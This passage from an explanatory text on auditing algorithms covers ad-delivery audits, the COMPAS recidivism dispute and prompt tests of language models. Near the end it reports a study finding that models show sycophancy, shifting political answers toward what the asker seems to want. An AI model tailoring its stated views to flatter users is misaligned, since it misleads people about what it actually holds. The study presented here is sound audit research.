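Facebook could still argue that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. American employment law lets advertisers take genuine job requirements into account, although it is unclear whether that law applies to advertising platforms. To address this argument, Imana and colleagues paired similar jobs in their 2021 audit. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where 98 percent of drivers were men, and for the grocery service Instacart, where more than half were women. An algorithm that selected viewers only by their qualifications should have shown both advertisements to the same share of women.

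On Facebook, the Domino's advertisement reached a significantly larger share of men than the Instacart one. On LinkedIn, the researchers found no significant difference. They also tested advertisements for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a jeweller's and a car dealership.

They compared the shares of women, p₁ and p₂, with the statistic

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

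Here p is the share of women in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the audiences. A difference is significant at the 5 percent level if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose Facebook shows the Instacart and Domino's advertisements 1,000 times each, and women receive 55 percent of the Instacart showings and 48 percent of the Domino's showings. Z is then 3.1. But if each person saw the advertisement three times, the 1,000 showings reached only 333 people, and Z falls to 1.8. Imana and colleagues point out that only the platform can check whether the observations are independent. An auditor should count people instead of showings where the statistics allow it.

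Pairing the jobs rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest. Facebook's software may have predicted that women were more likely to respond to Instacart's advertisement. The auditors had also asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advertisement, as an employer might. Because the advertiser requested this prediction and Facebook decided how to make it, legal responsibility remains open to dispute.

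### Misclassified audiences

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women their advertisements reached, but not the viewers' race. Ali and colleagues therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, then inferred viewers' race from the region Facebook reported. They could not classify the viewers for the roughly 10 percent of deliveries outside these regions. This share was similar for all the advertisements, so leaving these viewers out probably did not create the differences between them.

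Region was a confounder, because people in one city might be more interested in cheap houses than people in another. Ali and colleagues therefore ran each housing advertisement twice, swapping the regions of the Black and white voters the second time. The Black share of the audience still ranged from 51 percent to more than 72 percent, depending on the advertisement.

People who travel or move between the two groups of regions end up in the wrong category. If a share e of each racial group does so, then

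measured Black share = e + (1 − 2e) × true Black share

If e is 10 percent, true shares of 40 and 70 percent are measured as 42 and 66 percent, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 24. The same effect may have hidden a small gap on LinkedIn, which reported viewers' counties but not their gender, so Imana and colleagues had to infer gender from county. Facebook reported gender directly, so part of the contrast between the two platforms could come from this difference in measurement.

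Unequal error rates can also create a false gap, as with the unmatched venue names in the restaurant audit. Suppose an auditor uses a program to infer race from surnames and addresses, and two advertisements each reach an audience that is half Black. The first advertisement's Black viewers mostly live in white neighbourhoods, and the program misclassifies 30 percent of them as white, compared with 10 percent for the second. If the program classifies all white viewers correctly, the measured Black shares are 35 and 45 percent.

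### After Meta changed its delivery system

In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing advertisements. It agreed to limit a measure called variance, which compares each group's share of an advertisement's showings with its share of all advertisements shown to the eligible audience:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50 percent of the eligible audience, but women receive 60 percent of the showings, the variance is 10 percent. Meta's new system adjusts bids during a campaign to reduce the variance. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, so it may misclassify people.

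Imana, Shen and colleagues compared delivery with and without the system. Advertisers must declare housing advertisements, and the declaration switches the system on. The auditors therefore used advertisements for other things, such as golf and a hair product, and declared one copy of each as housing but not the other. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. Variance by gender was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 cases.

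The baseline makes the improvement look more certain than it is. The auditors could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that the system had adjusted. Those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. If the system had moved them all towards the wrong share, the audit would still have shown a success. But the raw figures also changed substantially. The hair-product advertisement's audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system and 43 to 44 percent with it.

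Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit. When the auditors declared the hair-product advertisement under either category, its audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black. Across all 36 pairs, the copies declared as housing reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups compared saw less of the advertisement, so the system had partly evened out access by reducing it for both.

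The settlement's measure of variance is also based on the number of times an advertisement is shown rather than the number of people who see it. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a gender variance of zero.

### Divergent delivery

These audits measure unequal delivery, but it becomes a confounder when researchers want to know which of two advertisements people respond to more. Meta's A/B tests randomly divide users into a group that can see advertisement A and a group that can see B. The algorithm then selects viewers within each group, and may select different kinds of people for A than for B. Researchers call this *divergent delivery*.

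Suppose women click on 4 percent of the advertisements they see and men on 2 percent, regardless of the advertisement. If advertisement A's viewers are 80 percent women and advertisement B's are 20 percent women, A gets a click rate of 3.6 percent and B gets 2.4 percent. A researcher who treats the viewers as randomly assigned will wrongly conclude that A is more persuasive.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. They also examined Lift tests, which compare users who can see an advertisement with users from whom Meta withholds it just before it would appear. The table shows how often the compared groups differed in characteristics such as age, gender and past activity. A standardised difference is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

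| Tests | Statistically significant differences (5% expected by chance) | Standardised differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,204 Lift tests | 5% | 0.16% |
| 181,890 A/B tests | 25% | 22% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at awareness | 18% | 5% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, aimed at purchases or similar actions | 32% | 14% |
| 3 A/B tests with the strictest settings | 5% | 0% |

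The 22 percent figure overstates the algorithm's effect, because many advertisers had deliberately chosen different audiences or budgets for A and B. The tests with matching settings give a better estimate. Divergent delivery was less common when advertisers asked Meta to reach many people than when they asked it to reach people likely to act.

The strictest tests also used a single still picture and showed it about once per person. Burtch and colleagues found 17 older tests of this kind with similar results, but a total of 20 tests is too few to show that the settings always work. Four of the five researchers were Meta employees. Outsiders can check balance only for age and gender. The researchers advise them to be suspicious if the t-statistic for either exceeds 1.5, and warn that passing this check does not guarantee balance in other characteristics.

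### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. It defines an advertisement as content that someone pays the platform to promote, which leaves out videos that a brand pays an influencer to make. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok personalised either kind of content for minors. They ran pairs of sock puppets in Germany for ten days in December 2025. One account in each pair had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other of 20 or 21, and both watched and liked videos about the same topic. A language model that could read images sorted the 7,095 recorded videos by type of advertising, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in about 90 percent of a sample.

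| Interest | Formal advertisements, minor | Formal advertisements, adult | Other commercial videos matching the interest, minor | Other commercial videos matching the interest, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 | 6 | 136 of 148 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness | 0 | 301 | 40 of 45 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming | 7 | 208 | 41 of 44 | 82 of 93 |

Solarova and colleagues concluded that TikTok complied with the ban on profiling for formal advertisements. The evidence is thin, because the three minors' accounts received only 28 such advertisements. Three of the seven shown to the gaming account were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the beauty account. This difference is significant under the researchers' test, but that test is unreliable for such small numbers, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08. The data therefore do not show whether TikTok profiled minors for formal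 advertisements. The minors may also have received so few of these advertisements because advertisers chose to target adults.

The evidence that TikTok personalised the other commercial videos is much stronger. For the minor interested in beauty, 92 percent of these videos were about beauty, compared with 6 percent for the other two minors. Each combination of age and interest had only one account, but the pattern was similar in all six accounts.

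Solarova and colleagues describe this profiling as five to eight times stronger than in formal advertisements shown to adults. That comparison mixes two delivery systems. Formal advertisements depend on advertisers' targeting and bids, whereas the other commercial videos reached the accounts through the ordinary recommendation feed. The accounts' earlier activity had trained that feed to show beauty, fitness or gaming videos, so it would probably have favoured such videos whether or not anyone had paid for them. Calculating the same percentages for the non-commercial videos would show whether TikTok personalised commercial videos more strongly than the rest of the feed.

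## Analysis of recorded decisions

The designs described so far require someone to use the system. Outsiders can't do this when only officials have access, as with software that rates criminal defendants for a court. But outsiders may still be able to obtain past scores and find out what happened to the defendants afterwards.

The records describe real people whom the system scored in actual use, and the auditor can compare the scores with what later happened to measure how often they were wrong for each group. But, as with passively recorded browsing, the auditor controls none of the inputs, and so will struggle to show that race caused any difference between groups.

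### How ProPublica audited COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. Journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, examined the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, which consulted the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Florida also has strong public-records laws, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016).

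The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the records to the cases by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They also collected jail and prison records to subtract time in custody.

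COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low scores. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

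| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk rating | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| Higher-risk rating among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk rating among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
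| New arrest among people with a higher-risk rating (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk rating.

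### The developer's reply

Northpointe considered the scores unbiased because a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. The company said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge knows the defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so can't apply a rate that covers only people who won't.

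ProPublica answered that the errors look different to a defendant. Someone who will not reoffend has good reason to care how often COMPAS rates such people higher risk. The two sides divided the same errors by different totals. The 805 Black defendants wrongly rated higher risk are 45 percent of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, but 37 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk.

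ProPublica then confused these totals, stating in its reply that 45 percent of higher-risk Black defendants and 23 percent of higher-risk white defendants were misclassified. The correct figures are 37 and 41 percent, so higher-risk ratings were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* contains a related evaluation error. It asserts that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, because the *likelihood ratio* is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. This ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and it shows how much a higher-risk rating raises the odds of a new arrest:

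odds after the rating = odds before the rating × likelihood ratio

For Black defendants, the odds rise from 1.06 to 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, which is a probability of 63 percent. For white defendants, they rise from 0.65 to 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, or 59 percent. The rating raises white defendants' odds more, but those odds start lower and remain lower.

### The criticism by Flores and colleagues

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on defendants awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed the recidivism scores for people on probation or parole. This is a good reason not to generalize from Broward County to COMPAS as a whole, but a weak defence of the scores in Broward County, because the county did use them for pretrial defendants.

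They also objected to ProPublica's two categories, since COMPAS estimates a probability and does not predict that a particular person will reoffend. They recommended repeating the analysis with only "high" scores counted as higher risk. In their own calculations, the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with either cut-off: 42 percent versus 22 percent with ProPublica's, and 14 percent versus 5 percent with the stricter one.

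Another of ProPublica's arguments does depend on the cut-off. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants higher risk although only 51 percent reoffended, and 35 percent of white defendants higher risk although 39 percent reoffended. These figures seem to show that COMPAS overestimates risk for Black defendants and underestimates it for white defendants. With the stricter cut-off, however, it would seem to underestimate risk for both groups, because only 27 percent of Black and 11 percent of white defendants count as higher risk, well below the share of each group with a new arrest.

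Flores and colleagues preferred a test from educational research of whether the same score goes with the same outcome in both groups. Among 5,278 defendants, they found no significant racial difference in the relationship between score and new arrests. They also calculated the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. It was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

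These results support Northpointe's claim that a score means roughly the same for both groups. They do not contradict ProPublica's error rates, which also appear in the critics' own tables. An AUC of 0.70 also does not show that the ratings are good enough for a court. Krafft and Zweig point out that judges never choose between one person who will reoffend and one who won't. In their example of 100 people, ten of whom reoffend, the AUC is 0.70 but only two of the ten highest-scoring people reoffend. In Broward County, only 20 percent of the people rated higher risk for violent crime were later arrested for it.

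### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Both sides had calculated correctly from the same table, apart from the slips in ProPublica's replies. Their measures conflict whenever one group has a higher *base rate*, which is the share of people who reoffend. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of higher-risk ratings that are right, and TPR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk. The false positive rate is then

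FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. A PPV of 0.6 means that two higher-risk ratings are wrong for every three that are right.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, with a higher-risk rating | 300 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, with a higher-risk rating | 200 | 80 |
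| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The tool is equally reliable in both groups by two measures, but people in the first group who don't reoffend are four times as likely as those in the second to get a higher-risk rating.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain the COMPAS results. If the tool had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would be 27 percent. If both groups instead had the white PPV and TPR, the Black rate would be 38 percent. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for 15 to 17 points of the 21-point gap that ProPublica found, depending on which group's PPV and TPR are used.

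Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Of the people with a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent in each group reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

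A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. It can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The proof applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a program's.

An auditor therefore can't infer from unequal false positive rates alone that the developer used race or that a score means different things for different groups. The proof does not show that the inequality is harmless or that Northpointe chose the right measure, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness, so there may be no real trade-off.

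False positives matter mainly because of what a rating leads to. If a higher-risk rating added ten months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend, because the false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants. If the rating instead gave access to a helpful programme, a false negative would do more harm than a false positive, because the person would miss the programme.

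Equalising the rates also has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level, with equal predictive values, would mean giving low ratings to about 70 percent of Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28 percent in ProPublica's data. The county could instead use a different cut-off for each race, but would then treat people with the same score differently because of their race. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* lists several other measures, such as equal ratios of false positives to false negatives. An auditor should publish the full counts so that readers can calculate the measures the audit leaves out.

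### The two-year error

Three years after ProPublica published its data, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified an error in how ProPublica had carried out its analysis, which most researchers had missed. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016. To observe everyone for two years, it should have included only people the county had assessed by 1 April 2014. It applied this limit to people with no new arrest, but kept people assessed later if they had been arrested again.

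Suppose the county assessed 100 people in October 2014, and 30 of them had a new arrest by April 2016. ProPublica's rule would keep those 30 and drop the other 70, so it would look as if everyone assessed that month had reoffended.

The rule wrongly kept 998 people. Without them, the sample shrinks from 7,214 to 6,216 and the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

| | ProPublica's sample | Corrected sample |
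|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black and white defendants | 45% and 23% | 45% and 23% |
| Positive predictive value, Black and white defendants | 63% and 59% | 55% and 49% |
| False negative rate, all defendants | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they cover only people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had selected correctly. The false negative rate hardly changed, because the 998 people had almost the same mix of ratings as the other reoffenders. If people who reoffend quickly had tended to score higher, the error would have distorted the false negative rate too.

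ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's claim of roughly equal predictive values is weaker, because the gap grew from about 4 to 6 percentage points. Higher-risk ratings were still right more often for Black defendants, but for both groups these ratings were right much less often than either side had reported. Northpointe had reanalysed ProPublica's files without noticing the problem, as had Flores and colleagues.

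Barenstein discovered the error by plotting the number of people by assessment date, separately for those with and without a new arrest. An auditor can make this check in minutes. *Survival analysis* is another safeguard, because it includes each person only for as long as the records cover them. It gave a two-year reoffending rate of 34 percent when applied to the full data.

### Age, race and missing inputs

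ProPublica also used a regression to make a claim about how COMPAS arrives at its scores. It compared defendants of the same sex and age group who had similar criminal histories and charges and the same later record of reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk rating.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct parts of the formula from the same data. They found that the score did not change linearly with age. After accounting for this, they did not need race to explain the scores. They attributed ProPublica's different result to its assumption that the relationship was linear.

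ProPublica's published regression differs slightly from that description because it sorted people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). But wide age groups can cause the same problem. Suppose a tool ignores race and, within the middle group, gives a higher-risk rating to 60 percent of people under 35 and 30 percent of the rest. If 70 percent of the Black defendants in this group are under 35, but only 40 percent of the white defendants are, the tool will give the higher-risk rating to 51 percent of the Black defendants and 42 percent of the white defendants. In a regression that treats everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age, the 9-point gap will look like an effect of race.

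The objection applies to Chouldechova's regression, which used a straight line for age. Among people who had not reoffended, the estimated odds of a higher-risk rating were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants with similar characteristics. Auditors can check such results by refitting the model with a curve for age or with much narrower age groups.

Rudin and colleagues cast serious doubt on the claim that COMPAS gave otherwise similar people different scores because of race. They did not prove that it ignored race, because different formulas can fit the same records. Their objection also does not affect the false positive rates of 45 and 23 percent, because ProPublica calculated these without adjusting for age.

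Nobody outside the company could settle the question, partly because the records lacked some of the inputs. Defendants answer a 137-item questionnaire, and ProPublica did not have their answers. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of these items do not affect the risk score, so the auditor also doesn't know which of the missing answers the score uses.

Missing inputs also make it hard to recognise mistakes in individual scores. Rudin and colleagues suspected that officials often miscalculated scores, because some people with many earlier offences had low ones. A typing error could explain this, but so could a questionnaire answer that the auditors never saw. When someone with no known offences has a high score, the auditor's own data may be incomplete. An auditor would need the completed questionnaires to tell these explanations apart.

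### When arrests stand in for crimes

All these calculations count a new arrest as a new crime, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some of ProPublica's "false positives" had probably reoffended without being arrested, and a few of the people arrested again may have been innocent.

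The result can mislead an auditor if police catch one group more often than another. Suppose a tool works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people, but police arrest half the reoffenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People with a new arrest | 200 | 100 |
| People with a higher-risk rating | 360 | 360 |
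| Of these, people who reoffend | 240 (67%) | 240 (67%) |
| Of these, people with a new arrest | 120 (33%) | 60 (17%) |

An auditor who has only the arrest records will conclude that the tool exaggerates the risk in group B. If the operator then lowers group B's scores, the change will introduce a bias. An auditor could also miss a bias that the tool shares with the police, as with the job site that copied biased recruiters.

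An auditor can repeat the analysis with an outcome that depends less on policing. ProPublica found a similar gap for violent crime, which police solve more often, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. This makes it less likely that uneven policing of minor offences explains the whole gap, but it does not rule out unequal arrest rates for violent crime.

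### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A court can observe what defendants do only after it releases them. ProPublica partly addressed this problem by including people with no new arrest only if they had spent two years outside custody. Most defendants were free for some of the study, but people with long sentences could not meet this requirement. The problem is worse for a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

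Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a higher-risk rating, and 60 in each group would reoffend if released. Judges release everyone in group B, and 60 percent reoffend. In group A, they use information missing from the records to detain 50 people, 40 of whom would have reoffended. Of the 50 they release, 20 (40 percent) reoffend. The rating therefore seems less accurate for group A, although it was equally accurate for both groups.

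An auditor should at least report the share of each group that the court detained, and can calculate how much the missing outcomes could change the result. In group A, 20 people reoffended, and anywhere from none to all of the 50 detained people might have done so if released, so the true reoffending rate lies between 20 and 70 percent. That range is too wide to support any conclusion about whether the rating works better for one group.

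### Scores that influence the outcome

The records also mix the effect of the score with that of the judge's decision. Barenstein cites research by Cowgill indicating that judges sometimes used COMPAS scores when setting bail and that longer detention affected whether people later reoffended. If a high score leads to detention, and the defendant loses a job as a result and then turns to crime, the score will look correct even though it helped cause the crime. If a high score leads to effective supervision, the supervision may prevent a crime, and the score will then look like a false positive.

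Another reason for caution about ProPublica's regression is that it compared people with the same later record of reoffending. If the score influenced that record, the regression held constant something the score had changed, which can distort the apparent effect of race.

Cowgill compared people just below and just above the boundary between two risk categories. COMPAS labels a score of 4 low and a score of 5 medium, although people with these scores should have similar risks. If detention rises much more between 4 and 5 than between other neighbouring scores, the label has probably influenced judges. To make this comparison, an auditor needs the score, the judge's decision and the later outcome as separate, dated entries.

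## Prompt tests of language models

COMPAS scores are easy to count and compare, but a chatbot returns free text, which may differ when an auditor repeats the question. Auditors test chatbots by sending *prompts*, the messages a user would type, and classifying the answers.

Suppose the job site adds a chatbot that tells applicants what salary to ask for, and the auditors want to know whether it names lower figures for women. Four features of such systems complicate the comparison:

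- Random outputs: a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, but even at zero, identical requests can produce different answers.
- Sensitivity to wording: "What salary should I ask for?" and "What would be a fair salary for me?" may lead to different figures.
- Silent updates: the operator can replace the model without changing the product's name.
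- Added layers: the product may give the model hidden instructions and search results, and filter its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that an auditor with only black-box access can't study the filters separately from the model.

### Repeating and rewording

Auditors can reduce the effect of chance by repeating each prompt, and the effect of wording by using several versions. If they use P wordings and send each one k times, the standard error of the average result is

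standard error = √[τ²/P + σ²/(P × k)]

Here τ is the standard deviation between wordings, and σ is the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same wording. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 60 percent of the time on average, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04, or 0.20. An auditor who sends one wording 100 times gets a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.002), or about 20 points. Sending 20 wordings five times each takes the same number of requests but gives a standard error of √(0.002 + 0.002), or about 6 points. Repeating one wording does not reduce the error from differences between wordings, just as collecting more results from one account does not reduce the error from differences between accounts.

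An auditor who wants to compare individual prompts needs more than one answer per wording. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models mention, cites earlier work in which five repetitions were enough to detect only large effects, and results became reasonably reliable only with eight or more.

### A test with only one right answer

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it.

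However, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The March version almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite, so GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but neither version was good at the task.

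Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On this balanced test, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The June version of the model classified 98.7 percent of the numbers as composite. The paper gives 99.7 percent because of an addition error.

The March version's 84 percent is weak evidence that it could test for primes. Always guessing "prime" would now score only 50 percent, but a program could score 84 percent by calling a number composite if it ended in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise. This works because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where 67 percent of composites end in one of those digits. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented this shortcut by leaving out numbers with a factor below 30.

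GPT-4's behaviour did change. Its answers shrank from an average of 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from a loss of capability, since a slightly different prompt might still produce the reasoning. They found a similar problem in a programming test, where the June version added text around its code. The original researchers counted the output as a failure because it wouldn't run as it stood, without checking whether the code was correct.

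### Forced answers about politics

Early studies of chatbots' political leaning often used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that gave this test to language models. Ten of them used prompts designed to make the model choose one of the four answers.

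The models often didn't choose an answer unless the prompt forced them to. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models, and even the most compliant one failed to give a valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides. An auditor who forces a choice and reports it as the model's opinion leaves out how the model usually responds.

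The forced answers also depended on small changes in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Such changes reversed its answers to 23 of the 62 statements. For each of the two models in this experiment, the most distant results were further apart than the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

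The researchers then asked for free text, such as a blog post, but still told the model to take a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and on 23 for Mistral 7B, a small open model. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to have encouraged agreement in general, which an auditor could mistake for a political view if most of the statements came from one side.

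### Political tests with realistic prompts

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues in three framings. The templates come from real conversations with chatbots and keep the original spelling mistakes. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt from eight models.

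Each model had a majority stance on at least 70 percent of the neutrally framed issues, meaning that at least half of its answers on each of those issues fell into the same category. GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 issues, but on 69 of them that stance was "neutral". The other 111 include domestic violence and racial discrimination, on which few people would want a neutral text. On 20 issues with comparable American opinion data, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. This result is better evidence of a leaning than the forced answers, because it comes from texts that people actually request.

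The result of a prompt test can depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions that divide American voters. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of 500 questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican" and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when it began "As a progressive Democrat".

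Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the contrast to *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In a separate test, 75 percent of the models' answers indicated that an unnamed asker wanted the Democratic answer. The researchers concluded that the ordinary audit prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. Their evidence shows clearly that one prompt can't establish a fixed political position, but it is weaker evidence that sycophancy is the cause. The models had more room to move right than left, and a model may treat "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to write like one.

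The political leaning an audit finds can also depend on which questions it uses. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), 66 models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss voter questionnaire, but with centrist parties on questions from actual referendums.

In lecture slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) suggested that a chatbot's political bias depends on the people who use it, so researchers need to observe real use. Testing with realistic prompts only partly replaces such observation. IssueBench shows what models write in response to typical requests, but not how often conservatives and progressives make those requests or what information the chatbot already has about each user.

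### Résumés that differ only in the name

Auditors have also adapted correspondence studies to language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants for 6,006 real job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. The researchers prompted the models for a "yes" or "no" on whether each applicant should get a phone interview. They also compared men with women for 13 of the models.

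| Model | Rate for white names minus rate for Black names (percentage points) | Rate for men minus rate for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

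GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by about as much as the large American employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment did. No later model significantly favoured white names, and the largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. Their evidence for the newer models is strong, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

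Only pairs with two different decisions affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 of its 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Race did not necessarily change all 1,396 of these decisions. Some may have differed by chance or because a particular name has other associations. Auditors could estimate how many did by adding pairs in which both names are white.

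Another study seems to show the opposite for gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions, for every model and both recruiter roles tested. DeepSeek's models, for example, favoured women for interviews in one study and men on pay in the other. The two studies may have tested different versions of the models, but a system can also favour different groups in different decisions.

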